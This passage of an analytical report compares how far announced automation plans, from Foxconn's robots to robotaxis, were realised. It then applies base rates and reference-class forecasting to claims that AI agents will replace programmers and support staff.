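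The split is suspiciously clean, partly because of hindsight. Foxconn had 10,000 robots when it made its promise, so one could fairly say that its technology worked. Counting Foxconn among the plans with working machines would give that group five successes out of ten, and the other group would still have none.

All three plans that called for more than a tenfold increase from an existing base missed (Foxconn's, Baidu's and Waymo's plan for Jaguars), but below that, the size of the increase predicts little. Amazon promised ten times as many robots and delivered more, while Japan and South Korea planned to roughly double theirs and fell well short. Comparing the pace a plan requires with the fastest pace so far is more useful. South Korea's plan required installing almost twice as many robots every year as the country had ever installed in a single year.

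GM also made the mistake of a huge jump to unproven machines on a smaller scale. It planned a "factory of the future" with 4,000 robots in Saginaw, Michigan, according to Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*. *GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008) describes an axle plant that opened there and had a little over 50 robots. GM closed it in 1992. If both describe the same project, GM installed just over 1% of the planned robots.

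Control over the setting helped Amazon, but it doesn't distinguish the accurate announcements in the table from the inaccurate ones. Foxconn, the Commonwealth Bank and Tesla (with Optimus) all planned automation for their own buildings and scored 3% or less. Waymo and Pony.ai met their targets on public streets.

Governments did better than companies, with a median of about 30% for their seven plans against under 1% for the 14 company plans. Most of the government plans depended on the combined decisions of thousands of factories, so one manager's mistake couldn't make them fail. They were also mostly about ordinary industrial robots, and the table doesn't show how much each of these two advantages mattered.

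Forecasts about many independent buyers were even more accurate. Across ten of them (four from the IFR, five from American firms answering the Census Bureau and one from employers in the World Economic Forum's survey), the median actual increase was about 60% of the predicted one, and the lowest was 18%. The forecasters also had less to gain from predicting a large increase.

Having money at stake doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and still scored 0%. But money already committed to a plan is some evidence that the plan will be carried out. Among the hydrogen projects planned for 2022 that had a final investment decision or were under construction, 15% of the capacity opened on time, while none of the capacity in the other projects did.

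Job numbers are the weakest part of the record. Only two plans in the table, Foxconn's and the Commonwealth Bank's, included a number of jobs. At the two largest employers, robot numbers were a poor guide to staffing. Amazon's workforce grew tenfold even though the company beat its robot target, and Foxconn's shrank even though it missed its target by 97%. American firms that used AI also forecast its spread far more accurately than its effect on their own headcount.

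### Why companies and governments announce plans

A company can benefit from announcing a plan even if the plan fails. Lu and colleagues found that the media and environmental rating agencies responded well when companies set climate targets. When companies missed them, share prices, media sentiment and environmental scores did not change significantly. None of the 88 companies that missed their targets seems to have issued a press release saying so, and only 16 said it plainly in their annual sustainability reports. If announcing brings a reward and missing brings no penalty, it makes sense for companies to announce a lot.

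Many automation plans are addressed to investors, who favour large numbers and near dates. Aurora gave its date for driverless freight in an investor presentation. Gartner's *Forget Layoffs* argues that the stock market rewards companies that credit layoffs to AI, and judges that 79% of the "AI layoffs" it analysed had nothing to do with AI. The figure is very precise for something so hard to measure, but it is consistent with what Amazon's chief executive said about his company's first round of cuts.

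A company negotiating with its workers may want them to believe that machines could replace them. The threat works if they believe it, even if the company never orders the machines, so it mostly inflates the announced number of jobs to be replaced. Foxconn had a reason to make this threat in 2011, when Chinese wages were rising, though there is no proof that it intended its plan as a threat. When workers can strike or go to a tribunal, a company may prefer to reassure them by announcing a low number or no number.

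Subsidies encourage companies to announce projects before they know whether they will build them, since only projects that have been put forward can get the money. Odenweller and Ueckerdt found 441 gigawatts of hydrogen capacity announced for 2030, and 97% of it had no final investment decision. They estimated that building all of it without a carbon price would take $1.6 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had offered, so the total includes many projects that were hoping for the same money.

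Managers also use announcements to set their staff a goal. A manager who expects 600 robots may ask for 1,000 because people work harder towards a distant target, and the company then meets only 60% of its plan even if everything goes as the manager expected. Officials whose careers depend on meeting a target have an incentive to set it low. China's plan to double robot density required only slightly faster growth than its factories had already reached.

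Vague wording makes any of these promises easier to keep. *An Empirical Study of Delayed Games on Steam* (2022), which examined a large online shop for video games, found that 52% of games with an exact release date came out on time, compared with 67% of those with only a release year.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

People also make over-optimistic plans when they gain nothing from the optimism. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. Planners think through the steps of their own project and overlook how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive on schedule, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each is likely, but if ten independent things each go right 95% of the time, they all go right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

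Experience doesn't correct this optimism. Buehler et al. (1994) noted that people can believe their predictions are usually unrealistic and still be optimistic about the task in front of them. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that safety margins are rarely large enough, because people start from their first estimate and don't move far from it. Aurora's first revised date was a year later than the original and still too early.

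Their remedy is to start from the outcomes of similar cases and then adjust for what is special about this one:

corrected estimate = class average + predictability × (first estimate − class average)

Predictability runs from 0, when first estimates are uninformative, to 1, when they are always right. Suppose similar past plans delivered 30% on average, a manager expects to deliver 90%, and managers' expectations have been a poor guide, with a predictability of, say, 0.2. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 42%. This works as an average over many such plans, but any one of them may end near zero or above 100%.

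Similar cases are often hard to find for a new technology. Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity measured, for example from a project's cost to the percentage by which it exceeds its budget, so that projects with nothing else in common can be compared. The realisation ratio makes welding robots and taxis comparable in the same way. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

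Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a practical method called reference-class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), he explains that the forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. He also retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum. The team guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its expert about comparable teams, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

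Flyvbjerg's own data came from transport. New rail projects attracted on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast, a realisation ratio of about 49%. Rail forecasts are notoriously poor, but that ratio is still about ten times the median for the plans in the table.

Flyvbjerg doubted that honest optimism could explain such errors. Bad data would make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and honest forecasters would learn from their mistakes, but costs had overrun by similar amounts for 70 years. In *Delusions of Success* (Flyvbjerg 2003), he blamed political pressure and deliberate "cooking" of forecasts, and noted that the penalties for overly optimistic forecasts were minor. He later gave more weight to psychology. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2022), he recalls that when an editor asked whether politics or psychology was to blame, he and Kahneman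 concluded that both were.

The public record can also be biased when every company estimates honestly. Suppose ten companies each estimate how many robots they could install in three years. Each could install 500, but their estimates range from 200 to 1,000. The company that estimated 1,000 announces its plan, and the one that estimated 200 drops the idea. The only plan on the public record is then for twice as many robots as the company can install. This could produce the same errors for decades, because new optimists replace the people who learn from their mistakes.

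### What a stated intention can reveal at best

Even honest and well-informed plans don't determine the outcome. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Manski (1989) asked how much a yes-or-no answer about the future could reveal if everybody knew their true chances. Someone who knew their chances would say "yes" when the chance was above 50% and "no" when it was below.

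Suppose 100 firms are asked whether they will use AI agents next year, and 20 say yes. Each of those 20 has a 50% to 100% chance of using them, so between 10 and 20 will. Each of the other 80 has a 0% to 50% chance, so between 0 and 40 will. The total is therefore between 10 and 60 firms. In general, if a share p says yes, the share that goes ahead is between p/2 and p/2 + 50%.

Even if every firm answers honestly, the range of deployment rates consistent with their yes-or-no answers is always 50 percentage points wide. If each of 100 firms has a 51% chance of deploying, all 100 will say yes but only about 51 will deploy. The other 49 or so will still have given honest, reasonable answers.

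American firms predicted their AI use much more accurately than this theory guarantees. In November 2025, about 21% expected to be using AI in six months. Under the theory, the actual share could have been anywhere from about 11% to 61%, and it was 20.6%. Most firms were probably close to certain whether they would be using AI, and the mistakes of the others cancelled out.

Manski tested the limits on real surveys, and some results fell outside them. Of the young people who said in 1973 that they expected to be taking vocational courses a year later, only about 16% were doing so, when the theory requires at least half. In a survey of American women, 66% of those who intended to have more children had one within five years, which fits the theory, but only 41% of those who intended to have their next child within two years did so in that time. Manski suggested asking people for a probability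 instead of a yes or no. A stated 30% chance of running driverless taxis by 2021 would have been much more informative than Ford's announcement.

The limits also assume that no single event affects everyone at once, and automation plans often break that condition. Five of the plans that scored 0% were for driverless vehicles. All five needed the same technical problem to be solved in time, so one wrong belief about software was enough to make them all fail. If their chances had been even and unrelated, all five would have failed about 3% of the time (0.5^5). Because they were related, the five failures are weaker evidence of dishonesty than they look, and in a base rate they are closer to one failure than to five.

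### The case for taking missed plans seriously

Defenders of these plans can argue that judging them only by their deadlines misses their value. The people who promised driverless taxis were wrong about 2019 and 2021, but they were right that the technology would work, while many of their critics were wrong about that. Somebody choosing a career or planning a city's transport over 20 years needs to know whether a change is coming more than which year it will arrive. By that test, the European Commission's cautious projection that 17% of firms would use AI by 2030 was as misleading as many of the overoptimistic announcements, because firms reached that level about five years early.

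The American robot forecasts of the 1980s also look more accurate if they are allowed a few more years. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) put the number of robots at work in the United States at 53,000, so the country had probably reached the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range around the middle of 1994, three and a half years late. The machines worked, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Japan had 176,000 industrial robots that year to America's 37,000. The forecasters were wrong mostly about how quickly American factories would adopt robots.

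Some plans were too modest, so it would be a mistake to discount every announcement as heavily as Foxconn's. Chinese factories installed far more robots than their government asked for. Amazon beat its 2014 target and later reached a million robots, which it had never promised. An announcement can also help make its own forecast come true by attracting engineers, suppliers and money. Chinese robot makers did reach 100,000 robots a year, though later than planned.

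This is a good argument against ignoring announcements, but it is weaker than it seems. Of the 16 plans that missed, only three have clearly been carried out since: Aurora's, Amazon's for drone service and China's for own-brand robots. Japan's plan for its factory robot market may be fulfilled this year. Ford and GM gave up on theirs, and Foxconn would need more than a century to complete its plan at its old pace.

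Being right about the direction is also a very easy test to pass. Almost anybody in 2016 would have guessed that there would be more driverless cars in 2026, so a company gets no credit for saying so. Its announcement added a number and a date, and people used those. A taxi driver who sold up in 2019 because a company had announced a million robotaxis for the next year would have lost several years of income, even though some robotaxis did come.

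## Judging claims that AI agents will soon replace particular jobs

Programmers, support staff and office trainees now have to decide whether to believe claims that AI agents will replace them, as taxi drivers did in 2019 with the claim that a million robotaxis were coming. Most of the prominent claims about agents come from people who sell them. The deadlines for several claims made in 2025 have already passed, so anyone can score them in the same way as a plan for factory robots.

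The table covers six claims from 2025. It gives separate scores for the leading AI labs and the wider economy because the labs get new models first and employ the people who know best how to use them. A claim that proves false at the labs is very unlikely to be true elsewhere.

| Who | Claim | Due | At the leading labs | In the wider economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Missed, ratio at most 47% |
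| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed, but over 80% at Anthropic by June | Missed, ratio at most 47% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | First AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | About a year late | Agents arrived, effect on output not visible |
| OpenAI | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | Not part of the claim |
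| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level office jobs could go | May 2030 | Open | Open |
| Gartner | Over 40% of AI agent projects cancelled | End of 2027 | Open | Open |

### Who writes the code

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He said that in 12 months we "may" be in a world "where AI is writing essentially ...". Fortune (2025) included the "may" in its article but left it out of the photo caption, where it wrote that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

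When Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, he didn't say whose code he meant. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, took the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own. It assessed the prediction seven months after he made it, when several articles were reporting that it had come true, and concluded that it hadn't. According to Ghosh's *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the new production code the company was merging. That was nine months after the last date Amodei had given for 90%.

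Google has published enough figures for a rough ratio. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put AI's share of new code at 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In April 2025 Google had said "well over 30%". Starting from 30%, the realisation ratio for the 90% claim is at most:

(50 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 33%

Nobody measures the share of code written by AI across the whole software industry, as EconoTimes points out, but two surveys give estimates. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 programmers and their managers, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. JetBrains, which makes programming software, found in its 2026 survey that AI wrote 47% of new code, according to Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New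 Code*. Neither survey gives the share in March 2025, when Amodei spoke, but a higher starting share always lowers the ratio. The ratio is therefore highest if AI was writing no code then, at 42/90, or 47%, for the 90% claim and 47/100, also 47%, for the claim of "essentially all" a year later.

Amodei's claim was much more accurate than Foxconn's plan for a million robots. At the labs it came true, apparently about a year late. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That is a good record for forecasting a decade of research, but this claim was for three to six months ahead, so a year's delay made the wait at least three times as long as he said.

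The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to the share of work it does, because someone has to decide what the code should do, check that it does it, and discard the parts nobody needs. In September 2026, three months after the 80% figure, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

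### The intern and the workforce

Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts this as a miss. That seems too harsh on the first half of the prediction, because Salesforce had agents answering customers in 2025 and a claim about "the first" agents needs only a few to be true. The second half was wrong for the wider economy, since about nine in ten of the executives whom central banks surveyed that winter saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. At OpenAI itself, the change seems to have come in 2026.

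OpenAI's own dated goal was a more accurate forecast. In the autumn of 2025 it said it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI made the claim, deployed the agents and judged the result, and the definition included no success rate. Ten weeks later, in a follow-up report, OpenAI said that its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The results were very uneven across tasks. Agents passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference, the software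 that runs a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Finishing fewer than half of such assignments would be poor work for a human intern, though it is still remarkable for software. OpenAI's claim also fits the pattern of the plans that worked, because the company already used agents every day.

OpenAI's goal did not include a number of jobs. The company says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

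By contrast, Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak controls. If 60% of the projects survived, agents would have a far better record than the 1980s robot plans or the hydrogen projects of 2022, so the forecast doesn't prove that agents don't work, though many people quote it as if it did. The forecast will be hard to check, because nobody has a list of the projects that existed when Gartner made it.

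### Half of the entry-level office jobs

Amodei's best-known claim, made in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), is that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. The interview appeared in May 2025, so the window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Because he said "could", the claim is more a warning than a forecast, though few of the people who repeat it treat it that way.

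The unemployment part shows no sign of coming true so far. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The evidence on young workers is more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

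It would be easy to misread that 19% as one young worker in five losing a job. In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of the young fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10%. The gap comes from both:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

About half of the employment gap reflects growth in other occupations that the exposed ones missed. Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Klarna also shrank by hiring less.

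*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists' summary of the new data, puts the gap at 15% in July 2025. It therefore grew by 4 points in 11 months. At that pace, it will reach about 36% by May 2030 and won't reach 50% until 2033. The gap compares two groups of young workers and doesn't count eliminated jobs, so it isn't quite what Amodei was talking about, but it is the closest thing to an ongoing measure of it. For his claim to come true, the gap would have to grow faster, which it may.

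Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, so the results don't establish how much of the employment gap AI caused. AI seems a more likely cause because the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and their payroll sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do.

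Studies from other countries are also mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which is close to the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026), and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Part of what looks like an effect of AI in one country's figures may therefore be a weak job market for young workers in general.

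### What happened to the radiologists

Claims about a single occupation can go wrong in a way that economy-wide claims hide. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would obviously do better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger scores this as a miss, and cites a count of American radiologists that rose from 30,723 to 36,024, or 17.3%, between 2014 and 2023. (The site's headline number for the same claim, 25.7%, is a projection of growth up to 2055 and shouldn't count as evidence of anything yet.)

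Hinton made a claim about what software could do and gave advice about how many radiologists to train. The number of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but not whether software could read a scan as well as a radiologist in 2021. Radiologists could have kept their jobs even if software read scans better than they did, because they also decide which scans to order, talk to surgeons and sign reports, and because cheaper reading can lead to more scans.

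### A procedure

Most of the mistakes in this report's cases came from skipping one of a few steps, so it is worth doing them in order.

1. Restate the claim as a quantity with a starting level and a date.
2. Split it into what the agents can do, where the firm will put them to work, what share of the tasks they will take, and how many fewer people the firm will then employ.
3. Start from a base rate. This is the reference-class forecasting that Flyvbjerg used for railways.
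4. Adjust for evidence about this particular firm.
5. State a range.

A firm might say that AI agents will replace 1,000 of its 2,000 support posts in two years. This could mean dismissals, posts left vacant or an estimate that agents will do as much work as 1,000 people, and the figures might or might not include contractors. A testable version would be: "The firm has 2,000 filled support posts today, counting contractors. On 31 December 2028 it will have 1,000, and agents will be doing the work of the others."

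The last clause matters because the firm could shrink just by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna mostly did. If 30% of the staff leave each year, after two years it has:

2,000 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 980

The firm would beat its target without a working agent, so headcount alone can't settle the claim.

Splitting the claim gives a first estimate. Suppose agents can finish 70% of the firm's cases, and the firm connects them to the channels that carry 80% of cases. They will get the easy ones, which take a person half as long as the average case. A fifth of the time saved goes on checking the agents and clearing up after them. The posts saved are:

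2,000 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = about 450

None of those numbers is pessimistic, yet combining them gives less than half of what was promised. The easy-case discount was even larger at Klarna. Such an estimate can still reflect the planning fallacy, which the base rate is meant to correct.

### The base rate applied to 1,000 posts

Past plans mostly worked or came to very little, with a few in between, so it makes sense to use three outcomes instead of one average. Say the plan has a 20% chance of delivering 90% of what the firm promised, a 40% chance of delivering 40%, and a 40% chance of delivering 5%. The expected number of posts is:

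0.2 × 900 + 0.4 × 400 + 0.4 × 50 = 360

These weights are illustrative. Weights based on the 21 scored plans from earlier cases would be 24% for success, 19% for the middle outcome and 57% for almost nothing, which gives about 320 posts. The example uses more optimistic weights because agents already answer customers at several large companies, whereas every plan in the record that came to almost nothing needed machines that weren't yet doing the job.

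The answer depends on the weights as follows:

| Weight on 90% | Weight on 40% | Weight on 5% | Expected posts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 145 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 240 |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 360 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 530 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 665 |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from near-failure to success adds 85 posts to the estimate, while moving them from near-failure to the middle outcome adds only 35. Two careful people can therefore disagree by a couple of hundred posts. An estimate above 700 requires a lot of confidence in success.

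Nobody should plan for exactly 360, because only the middle one of the three outcomes is near it. The forecast should be a range from about 50 posts to about 900, with 400 in the middle. A union negotiating over redundancy pay has to prepare for 900, while a manager deciding whether to renew the call centre's lease has to prepare for 50.

### Evidence that should move the weights

Production use is the strongest evidence. If agents are already closing 30% of live cases, and customers aren't coming back the next day with the same question, the plan looks much more like Amazon's shelf robots than like Foxconn's. If a plan that will succeed is six times as likely to show this as one that will fizzle, and a plan that will end in the middle is three times as likely, multiplying each weight by its factor gives 120 for success, 120 for the middle and 40 for fizzling. Scaled to add up to 100%, these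 become 43%, 43% and 14%. The expected figure rises from 360 to about 560 posts.

If the firm is still running a pilot after six months, the factors might instead be 1 for success, 3 for the middle case and 6 for a fizzle. The weights then become 5%, 32% and 63%, and the expected figure falls to about 205. These factors are guesses too, but writing them down stops one impressive demonstration from moving the estimate to 1,000.

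The next evidence to check is the company's audited figures. These are more reliable than claims made in a podcast, because auditors check the annual report and executives can get into legal trouble for misleading statements in it. For a support centre, the useful figures are headcount and spending on outside contractors, since a firm can cut its own staff by moving the work to an agency.

Signed contracts show what a firm believes when its own money is at risk. A firm that has given notice to its outsourcing supplier, or that pays its AI vendor only for the cases it resolves, has committed itself in a way that a press release doesn't. If a firm announces that AI is replacing 1,000 posts and then signs a three-year contract for more agency staff, the contract is better evidence of what it expects.

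### Why the old record may mislead now

Foxconn needed a million robots, and someone had to build, ship and install each one. A firm that wants a thousand more AI agents mostly needs more computing time. This can be expensive, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day with coding agents. But the firm doesn't have to wait for a factory to build machines, so software spreads much faster than robots did. Cross reports that 90% of developers in JetBrains' survey used coding agents every week.

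AI agents also improve after an automation plan begins. A welding arm that GM bought in 1985 could do roughly the same work in 1990, but an agent gets better whenever its developer releases a new model, which has lately happened every few months.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of the improvement. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. It was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the two years of the firm's plan that would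 multiply it by:

2^(24 / 3.6) = about 100

A hundredfold increase would bring the horizon to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. The pace of growth seems fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Over two years, though, a 10% change in the doubling time would put the increase anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

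Professional forecasters have been too cautious as well as too bold. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The latest estimate, 27 hours, is close to her guess, although the harder tasks make the two difficult to compare.

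The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The milestone is the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November the whole group moved its dates earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

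If Lifland and colleagues are right, lack of capability will stop being the obstacle for the support centre before the plan is half over. But their change of mind rests heavily on one estimate, METR's finding that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as AI used to. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues say that three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer, so their new forecast could also be wrong, in either direction.

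### Why it may still hold

Time horizons matter less for support work than they seem to, because a typical customer's question takes ten minutes and models passed that length long ago. The firm needs to know how often the agent is right, but METR's headline figure is for a 50% success rate. A support centre that got half its answers wrong would lose customers.

Time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. For an 80% success rate on 1 September, it estimates a projected horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

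Naam's comparison probably overstates the gap. Employees can give an agent any task, including impossible ones, whereas somebody has checked the tasks in a benchmark. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of those of the two companies whose data he had. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also points to a gap, but a smaller one. It suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours inside the company, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. METR itself notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when somebody judges the whole result than when a program checks it automatically.

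AI lags furthest on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code. It is much harder when a model must decide how to handle an angry customer, because a decision that looks right today may lose the account next year.

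Someone also has to be responsible for an agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him the wrong rules for a bereavement fare. The airline had argued, in effect, that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. A firm that lets agents issue refunds or change contracts will want people to check the expensive cases, and will have to pay them. It also has to connect the agents to its billing, delivery and customer records, some of which may be decades old. In the 1980s, integrating robots cost more than the robots themselves, and software agents have integration costs too.

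The best evidence that these things slow down output comes from programming, the occupation where AI is furthest ahead. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose writing code is a share f of the work on a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then the number of releases multiplies by:

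1 / (1 − f + f / 2.8)

For that to equal 1.3, f, the share of work spent writing code, has to be about 36%. The other 64% would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only about 56%. Further gains in coding speed therefore soon add little, and a forecast based on coding speed will be too high until agents take over the slower steps too.

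For the support centre, all this is reason to move weight from the bottom outcome to the middle one. Agents that already work elsewhere make total failure less likely, but review, liability and old computer systems are still obstacles to complete success. Weights of 25%, 55% and 20% give about 455 posts, which happens to be close to the estimate from splitting the claim into steps. Anyone who finds the AI Futures Project persuasive has reason to choose a higher estimate, and also to ask why the firm's own managers would need two years.

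For other occupations, the weights depend on how easily someone can check the work and how much a mistake costs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers had declined in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, and that employment of experienced workers had grown where the knowledge comes from practice. Customer service requires both kinds of knowledge. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that in exposed occupations such as customer service, employment held steady or grew for older workers and fell for young ones. A claim that agents will replace "support staff" may therefore be partly right about the people who answer simple questions and wrong about those who take over when a simple answer doesn't solve the problem.

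The firm's first results will also make the plan look better than it is. Klarna's assistant took over the easy questions in its first month, and these made up more than four-fifths of the work it had taken over after 21 months. If the firm's agents take over the work of 300 posts in the first quarter, a straight-line projection reaches 1,000 before the end of the first year. On Klarna's pattern, the total would still be under 400 at the deadline.
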